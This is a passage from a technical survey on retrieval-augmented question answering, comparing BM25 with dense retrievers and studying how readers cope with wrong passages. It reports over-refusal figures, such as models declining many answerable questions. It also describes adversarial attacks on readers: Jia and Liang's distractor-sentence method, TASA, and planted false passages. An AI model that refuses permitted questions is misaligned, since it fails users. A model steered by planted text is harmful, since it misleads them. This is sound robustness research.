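The accounting formula fits these results well. The top and bottom rows imply that a1 is about 0.75 and a0 about 0.05. With those values, the formula predicts an F1 of 0.497 for the middle row, close to the measured 0.485. Each lost hit lowered the score by about 0.7 of an answer, which is near the hard-ceiling case. The reader was small and was prompted to say so when the passages did not contain the answer.

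These figures compare noisy runs with each other. F1 at 10 percent replacement exceeded the undisturbed runs' average at any number of passages, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way. Random passages are also easier to ignore than the near-miss passages that a keyword retriever returns for a badly worded question.

In the undisturbed runs, Muthyam also found that a higher R can accompany worse answers. Going from three passages to five raised the hit rate from 0.778 to 0.834 but lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.426. Irrelevant text may have worsened the reader's answers or, more simply, long prompts may have been cut off before the question, because the reader accepted only 512 tokens (pieces of words) and the question came after the passages.

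Before any search, Muthyam split the texts into 80-token pieces and discarded very short pieces. This lost the answers to 23 of the 500 questions, so no retriever could have found them.

### Missing evidence is not always the retriever's fault

The common practice of counting wrong answers for which a gold passage was missing can mislead about the retriever's share of error, as Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. They tested a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions that require two to four linked facts. At least one required passage was missing for 382 of the agent's 551 wrong answers (69 percent), but the agent may never have sent a query that would have found the missing passage.

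The researchers then gave the agent a running list of sub-questions still to answer, without changing the dense retriever or the collection. The number of wrong answers classed as missing evidence fell to 234. The retriever could already have returned any passage found with the new queries, had the agent sent it those queries earlier.

The total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Part of the shift also comes from labelling. Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error if the agent with the list marked a sub-question as settled too early, even when a passage was missing. The original agent had no such category.

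The same distinction applies to a system that sends the user's question straight to BM25. If BM25 would have found the passage easily with different wording, the miss comes from both the retriever and the question, and rewording the question would fix it without any change to the index.

### Follow-up questions

Chatbots are especially likely to get bad queries because people leave out what the conversation has already established. After a message about a particular bridge, "When was it built?" is clear, but its only useful search word is "built", which matches passages about buildings of every kind.

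Suppose someone in the festival example has been discussing the Cannes Film Festival and asks, "When does it take place?" If BM25 receives only that message, the Cannes passage scores 0.706 and the Venice passage 0.649. The Cannes passage's lead has shrunk from 0.529 to 0.058, which is smaller than its lead after the misspelling of "Cannes".

The missing word isn't always in the user's earlier messages either. *ECAsT* (Al-Thani, Jansen and Elsayed, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for interesting facts about bees and the system replies that honey never spoils. The user then asks "Why doesn't it spoil?", where "it" means honey, a word that only the system has used. A later question, "Why are so many dying?", is about the bees again. Paraphrasing the first follow-up as "Why does it never rot?" makes retrieval harder because it replaces "spoil", the one useful search word left.

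*Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020) measured how much error the retriever causes in a system like BERTserini. The dataset has about 80,000 questions in 13,600 conversations. Annotators wrote a self-contained version of each question, and only 9 percent of the questions needed no change. The system searched 54 million web passages with BM25.

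| Measure (%) | Original questions | Self-contained versions by people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a relevant passage in the first 10 | 6.1 | 32.8 |
| Questions with a relevant passage in the first 100 | 11.7 | 49.4 |
| F1 of the complete system | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| F1 with the right passage supplied | 17.2 | 36.4 |

With the original wording, BM25 found a relevant passage in its first ten results less than a fifth as often. The reader also did worse, as the bottom row shows, with F1 less than half as high even when no retrieval was needed. But that reader received only the question, not the conversation, and Anantha and colleagues had trained it on self-contained questions. A current language model usually receives the whole conversation, so its a1 should fall much less. A better reader doesn't improve BM25's search results, however, so BM25 still needs a better query.

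Other tests show smaller losses. *TREC CAsT 2019* (2020), the overview of a shared test of conversational search, reports a median nDCG@3 of 0.286 for systems that had to work out what each question referred to, and 0.361 for systems given questions in which people had already made those references explicit. Different teams built these systems, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the missing context lowered scores.

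*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) used 110 conversations that people wrote while talking to a live system. BM25's recall@5 was 0.20 with the last message alone and 0.25 when a language model first rewrote that message to be self-contained, for instance by expanding "its address?" to ask for Apple's address. Sending the whole conversation worked worse than sending only the last message, often because the retriever kept returning the same passages.

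Missing references explain only part of the difficulty in these conversations. With rewritten questions, Elastic's neural retriever, Elser, had a recall@5 of 0.89 on opening questions and 0.47 on later ones. Yet 555 of the 675 later questions were already self-contained, and recall on those was only 0.48. They may have been harder or asked about less prominent passages. The writers used Elser while creating the conversations, which may favour it in the comparison with BM25.

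Katsis and colleagues also compared perfect with real retrieval for the same readers. On a scale from 0 to 1, language-model judges gave GPT-4o's answers 0.73 with the gold passages and 0.66 with Elser's results, while answers edited by people scored 0.94. By this measure, imperfect retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.07, and even with perfect retrieval GPT-4o scored 0.21 below the edited answers. BM25 had about half of Elser's recall and would probably have lowered the score more.

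*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of wording, retrieval and conversation. Handa and Azad turned 750 questions that need several facts into lists of conversational clues, such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They gave each question to ten language models in its original form, as a list of clues in one message, and as one clue per message, then averaged the results across the models.

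Listing the clues in one message lowered BM25's recall@5 from 45.6 to 18.6 percent. F1 fell by 11.7 points, from 36.5 to 24.8, the largest loss among seven retrievers. Without retrieval, the same change lowered F1 by only 2.5 points, from 23.0 to 20.5, so most of the BM25 system's loss probably came from retrieval. BM25 improved F1 over no retrieval by 13.5 points with the original wording but by only 4.3 with the clues listed, so most of the remaining score came from the models' own knowledge.

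Presenting the clues one at a time recovered 5.2 of the 11.7 points, because each message triggered a new search. BM25 was the only retriever that did better with the latest message alone than with all the user's messages so far. This fits its scoring formula, since earlier messages can act like padding. The result also depends on the test's design, because each message brought a new clue, while a message such as "When was it built?" contains almost nothing to search for.

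Better retrieval would not have removed the whole loss. Handa and Azad found that even in runs where the full question and the conversation had both retrieved all the gold passages, the answers in the conversation scored 11.6 F1 points lower.

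## What does the reader do when it is given the wrong passages?

When BM25 misses the gold passage, it still returns its best-scoring passages, and the reader has to work with those. In the festival collection, "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" brings up the passage about Cannes Lions, the advertising festival in late June. A reader that receives only this passage can respond in four ways:

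- It declines, because the passage gives no date for the film festival.
- It answers "May", correctly, from its own knowledge.
- It answers "April", wrongly, from its own knowledge.
- It takes "late June" from the passage.

Someone who doesn't know the date can't tell which of these months is right. "Late June" may look the most trustworthy because the system can cite a real passage for it. In the accuracy formula, only "May" counts towards a0, so a refusal scores no better than a false date, although it does less harm.

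### How often each outcome occurs

In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) counted how often readers refused, answered correctly or answered wrongly when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. They used the dense retriever ColBERTv2 to fetch five Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For 32 percent of questions in Natural Questions and 24 percent in TriviaQA, none of the five passages contained the answer string. Park and Lee prompted the readers to reply "unanswerable" in such cases.

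| Reader | Natural Questions: declined (%) | Correct | Wrong | TriviaQA: declined (%) | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8 | 1.4 | 95.8 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 94.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0 | 4.7 | 84.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4 | 0.1 | 47.5 | 58.6 | 1.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.4 | 2.9 | 79.7 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1 | 2.0 | 53.9 | 38.9 | 8.1 | 53.0 |

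Wrong answers far outnumbered correct ones for every reader. The counts don't distinguish between answers copied from a passage and bad guesses, but one example was clearly copied. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one reader answered Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager who had won a different first prize in 2012. The correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen.

Gemma's refusal rate is less impressive because the model also declined to answer 28.6 percent of the Natural Questions items whose passages contained the answer, compared with 0.7 percent for Llama 2 7B.

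Stronger models can do much better on public facts. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. They sorted passages with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 test cases. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly.

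Some of those answers came entirely from training, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the passages contained part of the evidence and the model filled in the rest from training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages included the actresses' names but not their roles. Such partial evidence and Park and Lee's instruction to decline probably each explain some of the gap between these results and the 2 percent for GPT-4o mini.

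Models also decline less often once they have passages to read. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Part of this drop is appropriate, because the passages answer some of the questions. But all the models gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

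Without passages, models differ greatly in how often they guess rather than decline. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 study that tests models on obscure facts, measures what share of a model's failures are wrong answers rather than refusals. That share was 98 to 99 percent for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but only 3 to 4 percent for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, about 11 percent on average for Claude models, and as low as 10 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some recent models are therefore much less likely to make a wrong guess like "April," but this test contained no passages that could mislead them.

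### When the reader matches keywords too

BM25 ranks the Lions passage first because of the words it shares with the question. A reader that also favours shared words will tend to answer from the same passage and so repeat the retriever's mistake.

Early neural readers behaved this way. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left SQuAD questions unchanged and added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program built the sentence from the question:

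1. It replaced names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites.
2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the real one.
3. It combined the two into a statement.

The attack turned the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The attack then tried up to five versions of the statement on each model and kept the one that did the most harm to the model's answer.

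When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from counting only the worst result across several candidate sentences. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2. In 96.6 percent of the new errors by the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely, the answer came from the added sentence.

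The errors were also related to word overlap. When one of the models resisted the attack, the question shared a string of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5 percent of cases, compared with 21.0 percent when the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded less often on short questions, because changing one of their few content words could leave the false sentence with little resemblance to the question.

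*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the Twin Answer Sentences Attack, which targets the reader's reliance on words that a passage shares with the question. Cao and colleagues first edited the sentence containing the answer. Deleting the ordinary content words it shared with the question lowered BERT's exact-match score by 18.6 points, from 80.9. Keeping only those words and the answer lowered the score by just 5.3 points, although the sentence no longer made sense.

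The attack takes the words that the answer sentence shares with the question and replaces them with synonyms. It also adds a sentence that keeps the shared words but has different names and a false answer. Together these changes lowered BERT's exact match on SQuAD from 80.9 to 40.1, and SpanBERT's from 88.3 to 54.2. BERT scored 54.1 with only the synonyms and 59.6 with only the false sentence. Human judges thought the right answer had survived in only 79.1 percent of the altered texts, so some of the drop comes from faulty test items.

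Questions that BM25 fails on create the same situation, where a wrong passage repeats the question's words and the evidence is worded differently. When BM25 retrieves none of the evidence, the reader is worse off than in either experiment because it has none of it in its prompt.

Both experiments used small models that could only copy text. The evidence of keyword matching in current language models is less direct. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared how models represent a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the similarly worded sentence was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was, though less often in later layers. Models trained to compare meanings handled changed names almost perfectly but had trouble with changed attributes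 and relations. The study didn't test whether this sensitivity to wording leads to wrong answers when models read retrieved passages.

### Random passages and near-misses

A passage on an unrelated subject usually contains nothing the reader could mistake for an answer. To measure how distracting a passage is, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, showed a model one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway.

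They then put such passages next to the gold passage and tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. The same passages tended to distract different models.

Among passages that a language model wrote for the study, those that discussed a related topic without giving an answer misled readers least, and those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been", misled them most. The Lions passage is dangerous because it contains a date as well as matching words, whereas the Sundance passage has no date for a reader to copy.

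Dense retrievers pose this danger too. Amiraz and colleagues found that the wrong passages a dense retriever ranked higher were more distracting to the reader. Reordering the results with a second neural model made the wrong passages near the top even more distracting. A better retriever makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for the reader to spot.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models by adding either a random document or a near-miss to each question. The table shows scores on two datasets whose questions require several facts.

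| Model | MuSiQue: clean | Random document | Near-miss | MultiHop-RAG: clean | Random document | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

The near-miss lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 50 points on both datasets, while the random document lowered it by 2 to 3. But the random document hurt DeepSeek-R1 far more on MultiHop-RAG, and on a third dataset, SealQA, neither addition lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than 1.6 points. A language model wrote the near-misses specifically for each question, so BM25's ordinary mistakes are probably less misleading. *MUDDLE* (2026) also cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved answers.

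Near-miss passages cause more errors when the evidence is missing. Park and Lee took questions that a reader had handled correctly and added one more passage, either a random one or a near-miss written to resemble the question. On Natural Questions whose passages contained the answer, GPT-4o mini got 2.7 percent wrong with the random passage and 9.1 percent with the near-miss. On questions it had correctly called unanswerable, the figures were 7.1 and 15.4 percent. After a near-miss was added, Mistral 7B answered about half of the questions it had correctly refused, compared with a quarter after a random passage.

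They also added passages that stated a false answer to a question the reader had answered correctly. GPT-4o mini switched to the false answer for 16.1 percent of Natural Questions and to some other response for 9.0 percent. When prompted to look for conflicts between passages, it found only 11.5 percent of them.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with no gold passage to contradict a false one. A retriever that weighted BM25 and a dense model equally supplied five high-ranking passages that didn't contain the answer. Told to decline if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 1 percent of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with a gold passage edited to support a wrong answer, for example by changing the singer "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". The models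 then answered 41.6 percent of the questions on average, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted name.

The first result is encouraging for keyword retrieval because even small models can detect that highly ranked passages lack an answer. The second test is harder than an ordinary BM25 miss because nothing in the edited passage reveals that the name is false. The Lions passage, by contrast, is true, and a careful reader can notice that it mentions the advertising trade.

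### What the defences cost

An instruction to decline is the easiest defence to implement, but it also removes correct answers. Setiawan compared it with four alternatives. The table's last two columns cover only questions the model answered correctly from gold passages under the plain instruction to decline.

| Method | Answered despite the false passage (%) | Wrongly declined, gold passages only (%) | Wrongly declined, near-misses added (%) |
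|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to decline | 58.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Decline if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 0 by definition | 8.7 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Decline if the closed-book answer differs | 13.3 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

The zero does not reflect the correct answers lost to refusals. With gold passages only, the plain instruction turned 378 answers into refusals, and 45.8 percent of those answers had been correct. The two closed-book checks applied only when the model was confident in its closed-book answer. They stopped most of the false answers but also discarded a third to a half of the correct ones. They make little sense for private records, where the model has no reliable answer of its own to compare.

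Larger models also struggle to decline at the right time. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and passages to introduce faults such as missing information, contradictions and false premises. The best of over 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly refused 73.0 percent of the faulty cases with a single document. With several documents, the best score was 47.4 percent, by DeepSeek-R1. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. GPT-4o missed 4.3 percent of the necessary refusals in the single-document test but also declined over 60 percent of the answerable questions. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning gave better results overall.

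A separate sufficiency check has a similar problem. If a system refused every question with insufficient passages, it would lose the 35 to 62 percent of them that strong models answer correctly anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and refused only when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by at most 2 to 10 percent, depending on the model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5 percent when the system answered about 70 percent of the questions. Gemma 27B gained nothing on MuSiQue. The check can't catch a passage like the one about Anne Archer either, because a false passage can still be sufficient by their definition.

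Training can make a reader ignore bad passages, but what the reader does instead depends on the training examples. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on highly distracting passages. Only half of the examples included the evidence, but the target was always the correct answer. Compared with training on ordinary search results, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 21.0 to 32.0 percent when the evidence was missing and lowered it from 62.4 to 59.8 percent when the evidence was present.

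This method teaches the model to answer from memory when the passages don't help. That may suit questions about well-known facts, but it could encourage guessing when the questions are about a company's files. Joren and colleagues instead trained models with "I don't know" as the target answer for some examples. The models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined to answer.

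Training against one kind of misleading text may not protect against another. Jia and Liang retrained a reader on their added sentences, which raised its F1 under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the false answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained reader scored only 39.2. But when Cao and colleagues trained BERT on their own attack, it also got better at resisting Jia and Liang's.

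Lee and colleagues compared several defences for Qwen3-4B. With near-misses present, its average score over the three retrieval datasets was 26.5 with no defence and 27.7 with a prompt about distractions. Training the model to imitate good answers lowered the average to 18.4. The average was 27.4 with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and 29.7 when the model was also rewarded for identifying useful information.

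### Evidence the reader never receives

No prompt or training method lets a reader recover evidence that is missing from both the retrieved passages and the model's parameters. When the retriever misses the relevant passage for a question about private records, the best the reader can do is decline to answer. Park and Lee point out that an explicit refusal at least lets the system try another search.

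## Are neural retrievers more robust than keyword retrievers?

Dense retrievers and BM25 can each find evidence that the other misses. Synonyms and padding usually hurt BM25 more, while rare names, codes and small differences between similar passages often hurt dense retrievers more. Misspellings hurt both. BM25 and most dense retrievers also do badly when a question and its evidence share only an underlying principle.

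BM25 counts each word separately, so a rare word keeps its full weight but a synonym gets none. A dense retriever compresses a whole passage into one vector, usually a few hundred to about 4,000 numbers. Training moves the vectors of questions close to those of the passages that answer them, so words with similar meanings tend to affect the vector in similar ways. Adding text on the same subject to a question may shift its vector only a little. But a single vector can hold only limited detail, and a name that was rare in the training data may barely affect the vector.

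A misspelled word in a question makes BM25 lose a match. In a dense retriever, it shifts the question's vector, because the network reads text as word pieces from a fixed list. A common word is often a single piece, while a typo such as "festivla" breaks into several pieces that mean little together. The other words in the question may still keep the vector close enough to the right passage.

### Dense Passage Retrieval and its weakness on names

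*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) introduced DPR, the best-known early dense retriever. DPR uses one BERT network to turn questions into vectors and another to do the same for passages, then scores a passage by the dot product of the two vectors. During training, the networks learned to score the right passage above passages that answered other questions and above a high-ranking BM25 result that lacked the answer.

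"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" illustrates synonyms with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", where the evidence calls Sauron a "villain". BM25 can match the films' title, but that title appears in other passages about the films too. A dense retriever can also connect "bad guy" with "villain".

The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved, from a collection of 21 million, contains the answer string. A year later, *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with its own BM25 setup and also tested a combination of both retrievers.

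| Questions | BM25, 2020 | BM25, replication | DPR, 2020 | Combination, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 |

Ma and colleagues reproduced DPR's scores almost exactly, but their BM25 scores were nearly seven points higher on average than those in the original paper. On TriviaQA, this reduced DPR's lead from 12 points to less than 3. They could not find the cause because the original team had not released its BM25 code.

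*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) then found that DPR did much worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities. Its test, EntityQuestions, turns facts from the database Wikidata into 24 types of question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 found an answer in the first 20 passages for 72.0 percent of the questions. DPR did so for 49.7 percent when trained on Natural Questions alone and 56.7 percent when trained on four datasets. On birthplaces, the version trained on Natural Questions scored 25.4 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for BM25.

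DPR did well on the people and things that Wikipedia links to most often, but its accuracy fell quickly for less common ones. BM25 was much less sensitive to how common they were, which is consistent with its formula, since a rare name gets a high IDF without any training.

Training on birthplace questions raised DPR's score on them from 25.4 to 73.9 percent, even though the training names shared no words with the test names. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [name]?", worked just as well, so DPR did not depend on the exact phrasing.

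Most of the improvement came from the passage vectors. Retraining only the passage network gave 72.8 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for retraining only the question network. Before retraining, passages about birthplaces lay in a tight cluster, which made one person's biography hard to tell from another's. But retraining lowered the score on Natural Questions from 80.1 to 62.8 percent.

Later dense retrievers closed much of this gap. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) combined DPR with a second dense model trained to imitate a keyword retriever. The combination scored 73.6 to 74.0 percent on EntityQuestions, compared with 70.8 for BM25 and 56.6 for DPR alone. These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they average over all questions rather than over question types. Dense retrievers can therefore handle names much better when trained to do so.

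Dense retrievers still struggle with uncommon names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models have "blind spots", particular entities they have trouble finding, and *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still lists less common entities as a known difficulty. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested search for unusual clinical cases. BM25 scored an nDCG@10 of 0.673, higher than 12 of 13 dense models, including all five built for medical text. The exception, BGE-large, scored 0.759. None of these models had more than 560 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger dense retrievers.

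### Rewording the query for current dense retrievers

Many current dense retrievers use a large language model in place of BERT. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these and two older models, Contriever and BGE-M3. It changed queries from four datasets in five ways and measured the relative loss of nDCG@10. The figures below are approximate. MS MARCO queries are web searches averaging six words.

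| Change to the query | Loss on MS MARCO | Losses on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One word misspelt | 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE; 17% for BGE-M3; 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed; 42% for Contriever | 24% for Contriever on Natural Questions |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 22–27% | |
| Whole query paraphrased | 13–20% | 3% on HotpotQA |
| Stop words removed | 3–10% | 20.5% for BGE-M3 on Natural Questions, 16% on HotpotQA |
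| Two words swapped | | 3% for Contriever on Natural Questions, more for several newer models |

Qwen3, Linq and GTE, which are general-purpose models built on language models, withstood typos far better than Contriever, possibly because their language models had seen so much misspelt web text. But DIVER and ReasonEmbed, language-model retrievers that specialise in questions that need reasoning, lost more performance than the older BGE-M3. Synonyms caused large losses for every model. Li and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing did little damage on HotpotQA because its queries are almost three times as long as those in MS MARCO.

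Li and colleagues left BM25 out of these tests because they wanted to use the same models throughout the study. They also tested attacks that plant documents in the collection, and some of those attacks use a neural network's gradients, which BM25 doesn't have. The study therefore can't show directly that dense retrievers are more robust than BM25.

The earlier experiments by Penha and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because their 43 TREC-DL-2019 queries are about as short as the MS MARCO queries and use the same web collection. In those experiments, one typo lowered BM25's score by 43 to 52 percent, a larger drop than any of the eight dense models had on MS MARCO. Perçin and colleagues gave the same typos to BM25 and two older dense retrievers and found much smaller differences between them. Better resistance to typos may therefore be an advantage of the newer general-purpose models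 rather than of dense retrieval in general.

On synonyms, the averages for BM25 (about 27 percent) and the dense models are not comparable, though they are similar, because the BM25 average includes many unchanged queries. One example from Li and colleagues is "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", where the program replaced "come" with "arriving". Some of the dense models' loss probably comes from queries like this one, which no longer make sense.

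The averages for paraphrases can't be compared either, for the same reason. BM25 is more robust than neural retrievers to changes in word order, which don't affect it, and to the removal of stop words, which barely affects it.

A retriever can lose a larger share of its score than another and still give better results. Qwen3, Linq and GTE scored 0.437 to 0.460 on the original MS MARCO queries, and BM25 scored 0.218. Even after a loss of 27 percent, each of the three would score above 0.31. They averaged 0.622 to 0.649 on the 13 BEIR datasets in the study, against 0.420 for BM25. BM25 beat the dense models on only one of those datasets, a collection of arguments called Touché-2020, where it scored 0.444 and the best dense model scored 0.357.

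### How much one vector can hold

Near-miss passages test whether a retriever keeps small details, and a mathematical result limits how many distinctions a single vector can make. Suppose that a collection has n documents and that for every possible group of k documents there should be a query that ranks exactly those k on top, with a score gap of at least 2γ over the rest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the vectors then need at least this many dimensions:

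d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

There are C(n, k) possible groups. Each group needs its own query vector, and the score gap means any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart. A d-dimensional space can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such vectors.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for groups of two, 52 for groups of ten, 425 for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Many dense retrievers use vectors with between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so this bound is not much of an obstacle for a reader that takes ten passages. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) also concludes that good retrieval doesn't require many dimensions, because the number needed for the best possible vectors grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

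Real models fail long before they reach the limit. Weller and colleagues showed this with LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts about invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 queries all have the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct answers. BM25 came close to a perfect score, while single-vector models struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20 percent.

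In a version with only 46 people, the best dense model still had a recall@2 below 60 percent. Yet 12-dimensional vectors can represent all the right answers if a program fits them directly to the test, so the number of dimensions can't explain this failure. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, raising recall@10 on the task from near zero to at most 2.8 percent. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) found the same pattern on more realistic data, where dense retrievers often perform far below what their document vectors would allow. It also shows that learning to place the query vectors correctly can be hard.

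All the texts in LIMIT have the same form and differ only in names and listed items, so every wrong text closely resembles a correct one. BM25 does well because the query contains the item's exact name. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25 lost more than 89 percent of its score and fell below most of the dense models, while Qwen3's embedding model lost 38.9 percent.

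Some neural retrievers avoid the single-vector bottleneck by storing a vector for each word piece and comparing them one by one. One such model did much better on LIMIT than the single-vector models but far worse than BM25. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some ranking tasks a single vector must be exponentially large, while several vectors of moderate total size are enough.

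### Questions that share only a principle with the evidence

Exact matching stops being an advantage when the question contains no words that help find the right document. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,384 queries that require reasoning to match to the right documents. Some are posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and their relevant passages come from web pages cited in good answers. Others are math problems, for which the retriever must find a theorem or another problem solved with the same theorem. For the StackExchange posts, annotators also searched Google for pages that were on the same topic but did not help, and added them as near-misses.

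BM25's average nDCG@10 was 0.145. Three dense models with fewer than a billion parameters scored about the same (0.137 to 0.149), and the best model scored 0.225. The gap was widest when retrievers had to find a theorem for a given problem, where BM25 scored 0.049 and the best dense model 0.329. GPT-4 had rewritten those problems as everyday scenarios, and people had checked the results, so a problem might contain none of the theorem's vocabulary.

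Newer neural retrievers do better on BRIGHT, a benchmark of retrieval that requires reasoning. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, ReasonEmbed averaged 0.379 on BRIGHT, more than twice BM25's score. But on Quora, a much easier task of finding duplicate questions, ReasonEmbed scored 0.485 and BM25 scored 0.769. A retriever chosen for its reasoning ability can therefore do worse than BM25 on ordinary rewordings.

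### How a test can favour one side

Several of these comparisons depend on how the questions were written. SQuAD's question writers could see the passage and reused its words, which Karpukhin and colleagues give as one reason BM25 beat DPR on that dataset. FORMBENCH has a similar bias, since Claude wrote its questions from the source passages. EntityQuestions also favours keyword matching, because its templates use names from Wikidata, which usually match those in the Wikipedia passages. It doesn't test nicknames or descriptions, which the Quizbowl writers used to defeat keyword search.

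Training data can bias a comparison the other way, in favor of neural retrievers. DPR was trained on 58,880 questions from Natural Questions, then tested on others from the same source. Sciavolino and colleagues cite earlier work that found that many test questions in popular datasets overlap with training questions, and that scores are much lower on those that don't. DPR's 48-point gain on birthplace questions shows how much training on a question type can help, even when the names are new. Such high scores are realistic for someone who has similar questions to train on, but a company with new documents and no past questions shouldn't expect them.

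Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025) encountered both biases in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*. Each query was a paragraph from a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the retriever had to find the earlier paragraphs it cited. BM25 had a recall@5 of 63.6 percent, against 61.3 percent for Ada-v2, the best of five off-the-shelf dense models. BM25 beat all five on four of seven measures, though Ada-v2 ranked a correct paragraph first more often. A dense model trained on the court's earlier citations reached a recall@5 of 68.6 percent and beat BM25 on all seven measures.

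The court often quotes the paragraphs it cites almost word for word, which helps BM25, but Mori and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers rarely search that way. The trained model also learned from tens of thousands of citations in the same formulaic style.

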